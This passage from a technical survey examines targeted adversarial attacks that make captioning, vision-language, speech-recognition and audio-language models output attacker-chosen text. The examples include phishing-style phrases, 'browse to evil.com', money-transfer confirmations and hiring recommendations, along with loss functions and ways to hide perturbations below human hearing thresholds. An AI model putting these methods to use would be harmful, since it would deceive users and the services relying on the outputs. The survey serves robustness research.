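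The evidence is a few example images, with no success rates, and a suitable perturbation may exist even when the search fails to find one. The result is still plausible because each word's probability depends on the preceding words as well as the image. A decoder trained only on short captions in one style may give some continuations almost no probability, regardless of the image.

### Fixing some words and leaving the rest open

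The main subject of Xu and colleagues' study was targets with blanks. The attacker fixes the words at certain positions, for example "A ___ dog ___ on the beach", and lets the model fill in the rest. This is stricter than the keyword attack, which does not control where a word appears. The blanks are latent variables, the statistical term for quantities that affect the result but whose values nobody has specified. The probability of the fixed words is a sum over every way of filling the blanks:

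P(fixed words | x + δ) = Σ P(fixed words, filling | x + δ)

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, three blanks can be filled in 10¹² ways. Xu and colleagues keep only the three most probable words for each blank, which leaves 27 combinations.

They search for δ in two ways. The first, expectation maximisation, alternates between estimating how probable each candidate word is in each blank, given the current image, and changing δ to make the fixed words more probable on average over those fillings. The second, a structural support vector machine, fills each blank with its most probable word, finds the strongest competing caption, and changes δ to increase the target's lead over it.

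The table gives their results on Show-Attend-and-Tell, with five targets for each of 1,000 images. The norms are on a 0-to-1 brightness scale and would be twice as large on Chen and colleagues' scale.

| Target | Success, expectation maximisation | Average L2 norm, expectation maximisation | Success, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 99.3% | 4.28 | 98.1% |
| One blank | 91.5% | 4.50 | 91.3% |
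| Two blanks | 75.9% | 4.69 | 84.7% |
| Three blanks | 56.0% | 4.86 | 75.3% |
| Three fixed words | 89.2% | 3.66 | 70.8% |
| Two fixed words | 86.2% | 3.56 | 73.1% |
| One fixed word | 89.1% | 3.03 | 85.0% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the drop from 99.3% to 56.0% to the uncertainty that each blank adds for the words after it. The blanks make the search harder, but they don't make the model more robust. The researchers made the partial targets by blanking out words in complete captions, so any perturbation that produces the complete caption also satisfies the partial target. An attacker could therefore fill in the blanks and aim for the whole sentence. Leaving most of the caption open does allow smaller perturbations, and the average norm fell from 4.28 for a complete caption to 3.03 for a single fixed word.

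The perturbations in the table are also larger than necessary for most target captions. When Xu and colleagues put ten times as much weight on keeping the perturbation small, expectation maximisation still produced 94% of the complete captions, with an average perturbation norm of 1.69.

Show-and-Tell was much harder to control. Expectation maximisation produced the complete caption in only 44% of cases, and later words failed more often than earlier ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model passing image features to the decoder only once, before the first word, so the gradient for a late word has to travel back through all the earlier steps. Show-Attend-and-Tell supplies image features at every word, so each word's gradient has a direct path back to the pixels.

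Xu and colleagues also ran Show-and-Fool on the copy of Show-and-Tell that Chen and colleagues had attacked. It produced the exact caption in 65.9% of cases, well below the original 95.8%. Expectation maximisation reached 71.3%, but with a larger average norm (2.35 against 1.74). Different settings probably explain much of the gap between the two Show-and-Fool results. Xu and colleagues held c at 1, so the attack could not raise it for difficult images. They also used the released code's default margin of 10,000, whereas Chen and colleagues report using 1. With a margin that large, the attack never stops raising the scores of words that already rank first.

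Xu and colleagues make a sounder criticism of how Chen and colleagues derive the logit loss. The derivation treats the softmax denominator as a constant, although it changes with the perturbation. This mistake matters for an attack that only maximises the wanted words' logits, because raising every logit equally would leave the probabilities unchanged. That attack succeeded in 52.3% of cases. The logit loss that Chen and colleagues actually used compares each wanted word's logit with the highest logit among the other words, so the denominator does not affect it.

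### Large language models as decoders

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) applied the log-probability loss to OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model that joins the CLIP image encoder to a language model with seven billion parameters. They fixed an L∞ budget of one or four brightness steps instead of searching for the smallest L2 norm. They counted an attack as successful when the output contained the exact target.

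The short target was "Please reset your password". With 500 steps per image, the attack produced it for 52% of images at a budget of 1/255 and for every image at 4/255. The attack produced the longer target, "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", for only 4% of images at 1/255 and 84% at 4/255.

OpenFlamingo can also receive a few captioned example images before the one it has to describe. With four examples, altering only the final image gave 53% success on the short target at 1/255. Altering the examples as well raised this to 86%.

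The targeted attack needed many steps. In a test on 100 images at 1/255, it never succeeded within 10 steps, but it succeeded on 12% of images after 100, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Spoiling the caption took far fewer steps. Ten untargeted steps lowered CIDEr, a score of similarity to human-written captions, to 39, compared with 84 for unaltered images in the researchers' main test.

Neither target is an ordinary description of a photograph, so the restriction that Chen and colleagues accepted in 2017 no longer holds in the same form. A language model trained on general text already assigns some probability to an instruction or a news report, and the perturbation only has to raise it far enough. OpenFlamingo's decoder can also use the image features at every word, as Show-Attend-and-Tell's can, which probably helps with long targets. Some sentences are still harder to produce than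 others. With only two targets, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a sentence's length from that of its initial probability.

Attackers can control later models in a similar way. Malik and colleagues' attack on LLaVA, described earlier, used Schlarmann and Hein's method and nearly always succeeded. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) introduced an attack called VMA, which it described as the first to control each token of a vision-language model's output with an imperceptible change. Schlarmann and Hein had already made such a model produce exact sentences two years earlier, using very small perturbations.

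Wang and colleagues compared VMA with projected gradient descent, a standard attack. They aimed for five fixed replies of different lengths, allowed changes of up to 16/255 and required every character to match. On Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, projected gradient descent succeeded in 27% of cases, while VMA, which uses the Adam optimiser, succeeded in 86%. A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

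The same caution applies to the encoder-only attack of Zini and colleagues. Its targeted success rate was lowest on Phi-3.5-Vision, at about 2% for every budget, and they suggest studying that model's architecture for its robustness. A natural first check would be to try a stronger attack through the whole model.

### Dependence on the user's question

Show-and-Tell receives only an image, but a vision-language model also receives a question, which affects the probability of each word in its reply. This doesn't matter if a service always sends the same instruction, such as "Describe this image", but in a chat the attacker has to guess what the user will type. Wang and colleagues tested each altered image with the question used to compute the perturbation, rephrased versions of that question, and unrelated questions. The table shows how often the model gave the exact reply the attacker wanted.

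| Model | Attack | Same question | Rephrased question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | VMA | 98.8% | 51.2% | 8.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | VMA | 94.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VMA | 85.6% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

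Attention Hijacking is Wang and colleagues' own attack. When a language model writes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which sets how much that token influences the new one. Wang and colleagues noticed that their altered images kept working on new questions when the reply drew mainly on the image tokens, and failed when the question regained influence. They therefore added a loss term that penalises the perturbation unless the average weight on image tokens is at least 1.5 times the average weight on the question's tokens. They apply this penalty to a random 40% of the model's attention heads, the units that compute the weights.

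The results show that dependence on the question is largely a property of the older attacks and that an attacker can remove much of it. But all the figures come from a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the budget at which Schlarmann and Hein's short target always succeeded. *CaptionFool* (2026) addresses the separate problem of making one perturbation work for many images, and does so by altering as few as 7 of an image's 577 patches.

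### Chosen words and consistent answers

A model that writes the attacker's sentence may still answer other questions about the picture correctly. Bailey and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhang and colleagues, made LLaVA output a fixed string 94% of the time with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The same limit was too small to make the model consistently assert a false claim.

Zhang and colleagues measured this gap on Qwen3-VL, a later Alibaba model, with 469 pairs of photographs. They optimised each perturbation so that the model would answer "What is the main object in this image?" with the name of the object in the second photograph, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. The altered dog picture passed if the model, questioned in three separate conversations, named the cat as the main object, confirmed that the picture contained a cat and denied that it contained a dog. About 24% of the altered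 images passed at 4/255, and the rate stayed about the same up to 16/255.

They attribute the plateau to the loss, which rewards the word "cat" but has no term for the dog. Their stopping rule probably contributed too, because the attack ended as soon as the target word became the model's top choice and so had little chance to use a larger budget. They stopped early because further optimisation made the model's language worse.

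Their alternative, TokRA, uses no question or target text. It changes the first photograph until the vectors that the language model receives for each region resemble those of the second photograph. The attack passed the same test for 38% of images at 4/255, 64% at 8/255 and 72% at 16/255. Qwen3-VL passes image information to its language model through four channels, and matching only three of them raised the rate at 4/255 from 38% to 50%. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged all the answers, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human ones.

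With TokRA, the attacker doesn't control the wording, because the model describes the second picture in its own way. Traces of the first picture also often remain. At 4/255, another 42% of the images made the model confirm the new object but still fail to name it as the main object or to deny the old one. Details of the first picture can remain even when all three answers are what the attacker wants. In one successful case, Qwen3-VL described the tabby cat from the second photograph lying on the sunlit stone steps where the dog had been.

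## Making a speech recogniser transcribe a chosen phrase

A captioning model writes one word at a time, so an attacker can raise the logit of the target word at each position. DeepSpeech instead outputs character probabilities 50 times a second, and the recording doesn't indicate where each letter of the attacker's phrase should go. The first targeted attack on this kind of recogniser came close to producing the chosen phrase only when that phrase sounded like the original speech.

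### Houdini's near misses

Word error rate (WER) has no useful gradient. A small change to the audio usually leaves every word as it was, so the WER stays flat and then jumps when a word changes. In Houdini, Cisse and colleagues multiplied the WER by a factor that changes smoothly:

Houdini(x, y) = P(γ > g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)) × WER(ŷ, y)

Here ŷ is the network's current transcript, g is the score the network gives a text, and γ is a random number drawn from the standard normal distribution. The attacker raises the product in an untargeted attack, where y is the correct transcript, and lowers it in a targeted attack, where y is the chosen phrase.

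The Houdini attack was good at introducing errors into transcripts. Cisse and colleagues tested it on a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2. The recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 12% on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. At the smallest of four limits on the size of the perturbation, an attack using the recogniser's ordinary training loss raised the WER to 20%, and Houdini raised it to 2.3 times that figure.

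Targeted attacks worked poorly. Even when the target phrase sounded similar to the original, the recogniser transcribed it only approximately. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the recogniser wrote "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". In the other published example, the target ended in "leave you soggy happiness", but the transcript ended in "aluse o yve have misser". Both attempts would have failed under the rule Carlini and Wagner later used, which required the transcript to match the target exactly.

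The formula may be partly responsible, because its gradient contains the factor exp(−d²/2), where d is the gap between the scores of the wanted phrase and the current transcript. The factor is 0.61 for a gap of 1 but about 2 × 10⁻²² for a gap of 10, and single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero once the gap passes about 14. If the scores are logarithms of probabilities, a phrase that sounds nothing like the recording would start with a far larger gap, and the attack would have almost no gradient to follow.

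### How CTC scores a text

The training loss that Houdini was meant to replace was enough for targeted attacks. DeepSpeech trains with this loss, called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each 1/50-second frame, the network outputs a probability for each of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, and a blank that stands for no character.

An alignment is a string with one symbol per frame. To turn it into text, CTC merges neighbouring copies of the same symbol and then deletes the blanks. If "–" stands for the blank, the alignment "a a b – – b" first becomes "a b – b" and then "abb". The blanks keep the two b's separate, whereas "a a b b b b" would become "ab".

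Many alignments produce the same text. In three frames, "ab" has five of them: "aab", "abb", "–ab", "a–b" and "ab–". The probability of an alignment π is the product of its symbols' probabilities, one from each frame, and the probability of a text is the sum over all its alignments:

P(y | x) = Σ_π Πᵢ pᵢ(πᵢ), over every π that reduces to y

The number of terms grows very quickly. A 50-character text without doubled letters has about 4 × 10⁸¹ alignments with a five-second clip of 250 frames. Dynamic programming computes the exact sum without listing them. It goes through the frames in order and keeps a running total for each letter and each gap between letters.

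The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of P(y | x). An attacker can lower it for a chosen phrase without assigning each letter to a frame, because the gradient gives the most weight to the alignments that are already most probable.

### Carlini and Wagner's first stage

Carlini and Wagner applied this loss to Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech in 2018. In a talk on the attack, they said the CTC loss was the only change needed to adapt the method from images to speech, although several practical details also mattered.

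One obstacle was DeepSpeech's preprocessing, a fixed calculation called the mel-frequency cepstrum that turns each frame of audio into a short list of numbers describing its frequencies. *Hidden Voice Commands* had found it difficult to optimise through this calculation and had built its commands one frame at a time. Carlini and Wagner ran the backward sweep through the network and the preprocessing together, which gave them a gradient for every audio sample and let them adjust the whole recording at once.

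The first stage solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · L_CTC(x + δ, y*) subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

where τ is the shrinking cap on relative loudness described earlier. The search uses the Adam optimiser for up to 5,000 steps. A single recording took about an hour on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, but the researchers could process ten at a time, which brought the cost down to a few minutes each.

Rounding to 16-bit samples could also make the attack fail. The rounding error is tiny compared with the perturbation, but a search for the quietest perturbation stops where the chosen phrase scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, so even a tiny error can change the transcription. Carlini and Wagner therefore added random noise to the recording during the search, which forced the search to find perturbations that tolerate small errors.

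### Leaving finished letters alone

The CTC loss reaches zero only when the target has a probability of 1, but the transcript matches the target long before that. In the one example for which Carlini and Wagner plot the loss, the recogniser output the target once the loss fell below 10. The target's probability was then only about 0.005%, with the rest spread over a huge number of other possible texts. Reducing the loss further adds distortion without changing the transcript.

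Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already writes "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but the CTC loss also rewards making the "A" more certain. The second stage therefore uses a loss that ignores letters already in the lead. It takes the alignment π found in the first stage, with the winning symbol in each frame, and keeps it fixed. With zᵢ(k) for the score of symbol k in frame i, the loss for that frame is

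ℓᵢ = max{ maxₖ≠πᵢ zᵢ(k) − zᵢ(πᵢ), 0 }

This is the logit loss from Show-and-Fool with a margin of zero, applied to frames instead of words. The paper prints the subtraction in the reverse order, which would increase the loss when the wanted letter scores highest, but its explanation fits the order given here.

Some characters are harder to produce than others. A single constant c has to be large enough for the hardest of them, and it then pushes the easy ones more than necessary. The second stage gives each frame its own constant:

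minimise ‖δ‖₂² + Σᵢ cᵢ ℓᵢ subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

It starts from the first stage's perturbation and brings the average relative loudness down from −31 to −38 dB.

The quieter recordings work reliably only against a greedy decoder, which takes the top symbol in each frame and reduces the result to text. A beam-search decoder follows many alignments and adds up the probabilities of those that give the same text, so it can produce a different transcript. For example, if a clip has two frames, each with a probability of 0.6 for the blank and 0.4 for "a", the greedy decoder picks two blanks, an alignment with a probability of 0.36, and writes nothing. The text "a" has three alignments, "aa", "a–" and "–a", with a total probability of 0.64, so the beam-search decoder writes "a". The second stage of the attack tends to leave similarly small gaps between symbols because it stops raising a symbol's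 probability once that symbol is the most likely in its frame. With beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original, but not identical to the target.

### Results on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten incorrect target phrases at random for each. The first stage produced the exact target in all 1,000 cases. In one demonstration from the talk, the recogniser transcribed an altered recording of "most of them were staring quietly at the big table" as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, from "It was the best of times" to "the epoch of incredulity". The target has 164 characters, compared with 50 in the original sentence.

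The table gives the relative loudness in each experiment. All the figures are averages except the one for silence, which is an upper limit.

| Starting audio and target | Relative loudness | Peak compared with the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Speech to a chosen phrase, second stage, greedy decoder only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech to 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
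| Classical music to a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | below 0.6% |

The search produced the chosen phrase 100% of the time, but it had no fixed limit on loudness. The wide interval given earlier means that some of the perturbations were far from quiet.

For music, Carlini and Wagner used five-second clips without speech and raised the number of steps to 20,000. The distortion was 11 dB larger than for speech, so its peak was about 3.5 times as high relative to the recording, though they call it slightly larger.

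In the experiment at 50 characters a second, each frame must produce one character. The alignment is therefore the text itself, so the attack can use the per-frame loss from the start without searching for an alignment. A text with a doubled letter cannot reach this rate because it needs an extra frame for the blank between the two copies.

### Why silence is easy and long targets are hard

To make DeepSpeech write nothing, an attacker can aim for the empty text. Carlini and Wagner got slightly better results by also accepting any string of spaces, so that in each frame either the blank or the space could win:

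ℓᵢ = max{ maxₖ∉S zᵢ(k) − maxₖ∈S zᵢ(k), 0 }, where S contains the blank and the space

This formula, too, appears in the paper with its sign reversed.

The low distortion makes sense given how CTC works. People speak at roughly 15 characters a second and DeepSpeech labels 50 frames a second, so many frames in ordinary speech are probably blank already. To produce an empty transcript, the attacker only has to suppress the letters in the remaining frames, whereas a chosen phrase also needs the right letters in the right order.

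Each additional character in the target required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, so a target 50 characters longer would need one about 5 dB louder, or 1.8 times the peak amplitude. Longer recordings made the attack easier. The two effects roughly cancelled out, though Carlini and Wagner could not establish the cancellation with statistical significance. They link the second effect to how easily the attack can silence sounds. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attack can suppress the unwanted ones and keep a sequence that nearly spells the target. In a short recording, it has to create letters for which the speech provides no evidence.

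The last few letters also take up most of the computing time. In *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019) attacked DeepSpeech and counted how many single-character edits the transcript still needed to match the target throughout the search. Going from three remaining edits to two took 7.5% of the time, from two to one 15.4%, and from one to none 32.2%. During these final stages, most of the recording no longer needed any change.

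To fix wrong characters in the transcript, Liu and colleagues find the stretch of audio that corresponds to them and multiply the perturbation there by a weight greater than 1. Once the transcript matches the chosen phrase, the attack takes smaller steps to look for a quieter perturbation. It also leaves a quarter of the audio samples unchanged. They report that every attempt succeeded, that the attack took an average of 251 seconds per recording, and that the perturbation had a relative loudness of −46.9 dB. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's second stage, the weighting does not depend on a fixed alignment, and the researchers say it also works against beam search.

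The quality gain is large, at almost 9 dB over Carlini and Wagner's best average, but the speed gain is smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues compare their 251 seconds with the hour that Carlini and Wagner needed for one recording. When Carlini and Wagner processed ten recordings together, they needed only a few minutes for each.

### Decoders that write token by token

The CTC attack also works on newer networks with the same kind of output. One is wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled speech before it is trained on transcripts. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, builds on the attack to make this network transcribe exact phrases, and adds simulated room acoustics so that the recordings also work when played through a loudspeaker.

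Many other recognisers generate text one token at a time, as captioning models do. An attacker needs no alignments for these recognisers and can use the log-probability loss with teacher forcing, as in the caption attacks.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tested how much the decoder matters. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on two recognisers, each in two versions, one with a CTC output and one with a token-by-token decoder. One recogniser's encoder was an LSTM, which reads the audio in order and carries a memory forward. The other's was a Transformer, which can relate any moment of the audio to any other. The attack ran for up to 5,000 steps on 100 recordings. The target for each recording was whichever of three sentences was closest in length.

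| Encoder | Output | Exact target | Average SNR | Norm compared with the recording's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | CTC | 91% | 23 dB | 7.1% |
| LSTM | token by token | 66% | 14 dB | 20% |
| Transformer | CTC | 100% | 40 dB | 1.0% |
| Transformer | token by token | 100% | 37 dB | 1.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | CTC | 100% | 32 dB | 2.5% |

With the same encoder, the token-by-token decoder required a perturbation 9 dB louder for the LSTM and 3 dB louder for the Transformer. Olivier and Raj suspect that the extra layers only make the gradients harder to use. If so, a better search could remove the difference. The choice of encoder mattered more. The Transformers made fewer errors than the LSTMs on ordinary speech, but much quieter perturbations could make them transcribe the chosen phrase.

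Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, found even larger differences among token-by-token models. They made 300 attempts on each of four recognisers. Among the versions trained without added noise, attacks on a Transformer always produced the target phrase, at an average relative loudness of −56 dB, and first succeeded after about 19 steps. Attacks on two recognisers with recurrent networks and token-by-token decoders succeeded 88% of the time at −27 dB and 98% of the time at −42 dB. These two have similar designs but differ in the number of tokens they can output and in the language model that helps choose among them. Attacks on a wav2vec 2.0 model with CTC succeeded every time at −35 dB.

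A token-by-token decoder therefore does not by itself protect a recogniser. The −56 dB figure may exaggerate how fragile well-trained Transformers are, because Pizzi and colleagues trained on only 100 hours of speech, and their Transformer transcribed just 65% of unaltered recordings without an error.

### Whisper's first token

Whisper also writes token by token, but OpenAI trained it on hundreds of thousands of hours of varied speech. When Olivier and Raj ran the usual attack on it, they had trouble reaching the target and noticed that the first token was especially hard to change. They gave it more weight. If ℓₜ is the loss on token t of a target with T tokens, their version is

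L = [ (1 + λ) ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T ] / (T + λ)

With λ = 1, the value used, the first token counts twice, so in a ten-token target its share of the total weight rises from 10% to 18%.

They do not explain why the first token is harder to change, but the way the decoder works suggests a reason. Each later token follows words from the attacker's own sentence, which already make it more likely. No words come before the first token, so the altered audio alone has to make Whisper begin with "OK" when the speaker says something else.

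The target phrase was always "OK Google, browse to evil.com". An attack succeeded only if Whisper, using beam search with five candidates, transcribed the phrase exactly. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Size | Parameters | English-only model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 16 of 17, 41.3 dB | 14 of 17, 36.6 dB |
| Base | 74 million | 17 of 17, 38.7 dB | 13 of 17, 35.1 dB |
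| Small | 244 million | 14 of 17, 40.0 dB | 9 of 17, 32.0 dB |
| Medium | 769 million | 13 of 17, 40.5 dB | 11 of 17, 29.5 dB |
| Large | 1,550 million | – | 14 of 17, 26.6 dB |

With only 17 recordings, the success rates are very imprecise. The lowest and highest rates among the multilingual models, 53% and 82%, differ by five successful attacks. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 28% to 77% and from about 57% to 96%, so the experiment cannot show that the small model is harder to attack than the large one.

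The trend in loudness is clearer. Among the multilingual models, the average SNR falls with every increase in size, and the perturbation's norm grows from 1.5% to 4.7% of the recording's. Size alone does not explain this, because the English-only models stay near 40 dB at every size. At medium size, the multilingual model needed a perturbation 3.5 times as large as the English-only model's. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may make a model more robust to targeted attacks.

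Two features of the experiment complicate that reading. The averages for the medium and large models fall below the researchers' 30 dB cut-off, so a strict count of successes would be lower for both. The researchers also penalised perturbation size four times as heavily for the three larger models as for tiny and base. A heavier penalty favours quiet perturbations, so it does not explain the loud ones, but it may have prevented some attacks from succeeding.

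The search also ran for only 2,000 steps, which took about 25 minutes per recording for the medium model on an Nvidia A100. A longer search might have succeeded on some of the recordings where the attack on Whisper failed, as it did on some images in the caption attacks on OpenFlamingo.

Later work has done little to settle this. Xie and colleagues found in June 2026 that none of four transferred attacks had much effect on a small Whisper model, and they left the limits of white-box attacks on Whisper to future research. *TransferBreaker*, from October 2026, covers Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 but measures damage to the correct transcript. Its account of the methods gives one reason why targeted tests are less routine for speech than for images. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on image classifiers, includes a targeted one that needs classes ranked by logit. *TransferBreaker* leaves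 it out because a recogniser's output is a sequence with no such ranking.

### Chosen replies from audio-language models

Recent work on targeted attacks has mostly shifted to audio-language models, which join an audio encoder to a large language model and can respond to a recording as well as transcribe it. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, uses the encoder from Whisper large-v3. Recognisers such as Qwen3-ASR have the same general design, so these experiments are also relevant to transcription.

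Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen" and two longer commands, one to delete calendar events and one to send money. They minimised the target's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) over 5,000 steps. They tried clips of two and four seconds and limited the amplitude to 1% or 10% of the maximum. Each of the 12 combinations of target, clip length and amplitude limit produced the exact string in all ten runs, which used different random choices of output tokens.

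However, the noise was the whole input and the text prompt was empty, so the attack had no speech to override and no original recording whose sound it had to preserve. By the definition used for adversarial perturbations, these sounds are built from scratch. Sadasivan and colleagues' experiment shows that a very faint sound can control the output when there is no other input, which is easier than replacing what a speaker says.

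In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) did start from real recordings. In one test, they altered 50 spoken banking requests so that the model's reply would contain a chosen string, such as a confirmation of a transfer. They changed the numbers that EnCodec, a neural network for audio compression, uses to represent a recording, and converted the result back into sound. They used this method because such changes survive compression. The table shows how often the string appeared word for word when the model received the uncompressed file. The budget is the limit on how much EnCodec's numbers can change, not the audio samples.

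| Budget | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 30% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 88% | 82% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 90% | 68% |

These perturbations are loud. At the middle budget, the SNR for Qwen2-Audio was about 5.8 dB, so the perturbation's norm was roughly half the recording's. Relative to the recording, the perturbation was about 11 times as large as the one Olivier and Raj needed for the largest Whisper model. Some of the difference must arise because the attack had to survive compression, and some may come from the conversion through EnCodec. The results therefore show that current audio-language models will repeat an attacker's string, but they provide little evidence of how quiet the perturbation could be if the attacker can deliver the file unchanged.

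The language of the recording also affected how often the attack succeeded. Roh and colleagues attacked recordings of job interviews to make models that had been given English instructions recommend advancing the candidate. At the middle budget, Qwen2-Audio gave the recommendation for 92% of the English recordings but only 29% of the Mandarin ones, and Qwen2.5-Omni for 84% and 21%. With 25 English and 24 Mandarin recordings, these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The researchers think the attack works better when the recording and the instructions are in the same language, but they did not test this explanation with Mandarin instructions.

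An attacker may not need gradients from the language model. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) synthesised a recording of the command they wanted and adjusted a perturbation until the encoder's output for the altered audio resembled its output for that recording. Qwen2-Audio then usually wrote the command exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation, and the same perturbation worked on many recordings. This attack worked, unlike those on Show-and-Tell's image classifier, probably because it matched the encoder's full output, frame by frame, and not just a label derived from it.

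Long targets remain difficult. Roh and colleagues tried targets of 2 to 32 words on three 25-second music clips with Qwen2-Audio. Targets of up to eight words worked on all three clips except under the heaviest compression, targets of 15 to 20 words worked less reliably, and the attack failed at 32 words. The audio's capacity for text probably isn't the limit, since 32 words in 25 seconds is slower than ordinary speech, and Carlini and Wagner reached 50 characters a second on DeepSpeech.

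The final loss suggests that the attack came close even at 32 words. It rose about fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.052, but if this is the usual average per token and the target had about 40 tokens, the model still gave the full sentence a probability of roughly 12%. A single low-probability token could account for the whole shortfall. The search stopped after 1,000 steps, and Liu and colleagues' timings on DeepSpeech suggest that additional steps would matter most for correcting the last wrong characters.

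## Why people do not notice the change

Attack papers often call a perturbation "imperceptible", which can mean three things. The strongest claim is that someone comparing the original with the altered version cannot tell them apart. A weaker claim is that the altered version seems normal to someone who sees or hears it without the original. The weakest is that the meaning stays the same, so a listener still hears the original sentence, or a viewer still sees a dog, even if the recording hisses or the picture looks grainy.

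Researchers use different experiments to test different claims about what people notice. To test whether people can tell the original from the altered version, they present both and ask which is the original, or whether the two differ. To test whether the altered version seems normal on its own, they present one item at a time and ask whether anything seems wrong. To test whether people still recognize the original content, they ask them to write down the sentence or name the object. An attack can easily pass the last test and fail the first. In practice, whether the altered version seems normal on its own often matters most, because people who hear a recording or scroll past a photograph seldom have the original for comparison.

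What researchers tell participants also affects the result. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes an attack that plays a short sound before the speech. In the listening study, 20 people heard these sounds mixed with traffic noise, alarms and door knocks, and the researchers told them that all the clips were ordinary recordings. This resembles real use, where nobody expects an attack, but unsuspecting listeners are less likely to report an odd sound than people looking for tampering.

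### Masking and the threshold in quiet

Some sounds are too faint to hear even in a silent room. The level at which a tone becomes audible, called the threshold in quiet, depends on its frequency. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use this approximation, with the frequency f in hertz and the result in decibels:

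Q(f) = 3.64 (f/1000)^−0.8 − 6.5 exp(−0.6 (f/1000 − 3.3)²) + 0.001 (f/1000)⁴

The formula gives 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, close to where the ear is most sensitive.

A loud sound raises this threshold at nearby frequencies, an effect called frequency masking. The ear separates sound into frequency bands, and a faint tone is hard to hear when a much louder one falls in the same band or a neighbouring one. Researchers divide the range from 20 Hz to 16,000 Hz into 24 bands, each 1 Bark wide. The table shows the effect of a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, calculated from Qin and colleagues' formulas.

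| Frequency of the faint tone | Audible in quiet above | Audible beside the loud tone above |
|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz, one Bark lower | 4 dB | 25 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3 dB | 52 dB |
| 1,170 Hz, one Bark higher | 3 dB | 32 dB |

A sound masks a wider range of frequencies above its own than below, and the upper range widens as the sound gets louder. At frequencies above a 60 dB tone, the masking threshold falls by about 20 dB per Bark, but for an 80 dB tone it falls by only 12 dB per Bark.

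Speech contains many loud components that change from moment to moment, so Qin and colleagues recalculate the masking threshold every 32 milliseconds over 128-millisecond windows. They add together the effects of all the loud peaks and the threshold in quiet. MP3 compression uses the same principle to select which details of a recording to discard.

An audio file doesn't specify how loudly someone will play it, so Qin and colleagues assumed a volume for their calculation, setting the loudest component at 96 dB. If a listener plays the file louder than that, noise that was below the threshold in quiet may become audible.

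### Keeping the perturbation under the threshold

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser in which a neural network estimates the speech sounds and a separate search turns them into words. After each step, they compared the added noise with the threshold at every moment and frequency, and scaled the gradient by how far the noise was below it. Where the noise had reached the threshold, the gradient became zero. They could also let the noise exceed the threshold by a set number of decibels.

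Strict thresholds made the attack much harder. After 500 steps on speech recordings, the word error rate against the attacker's text was 2% without thresholds, 11% with a 40 dB allowance, 36% with a 20 dB allowance and 138% with no allowance. Most attempts still succeeded when the search ran for up to 5,000 steps. Out of 100 attempts per setting, failures ranged from 2 for speech with a 40 dB allowance to 9 for music with no allowance.

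Even with no allowance, some noise rose above the thresholds, because a change at one frequency also affects its neighbours. By Schönherr and colleagues' measure, the average excess in speech was 3.1 dB, compared with 10.1 dB when they ignored the thresholds. The SNR was also lower with no allowance (19.4 dB) than with an allowance of 20 dB (21.8 dB). The recordings with no allowance contained more noise in total, but less of it exceeded the thresholds, so ranking attacks by SNR alone can misjudge which is more audible.

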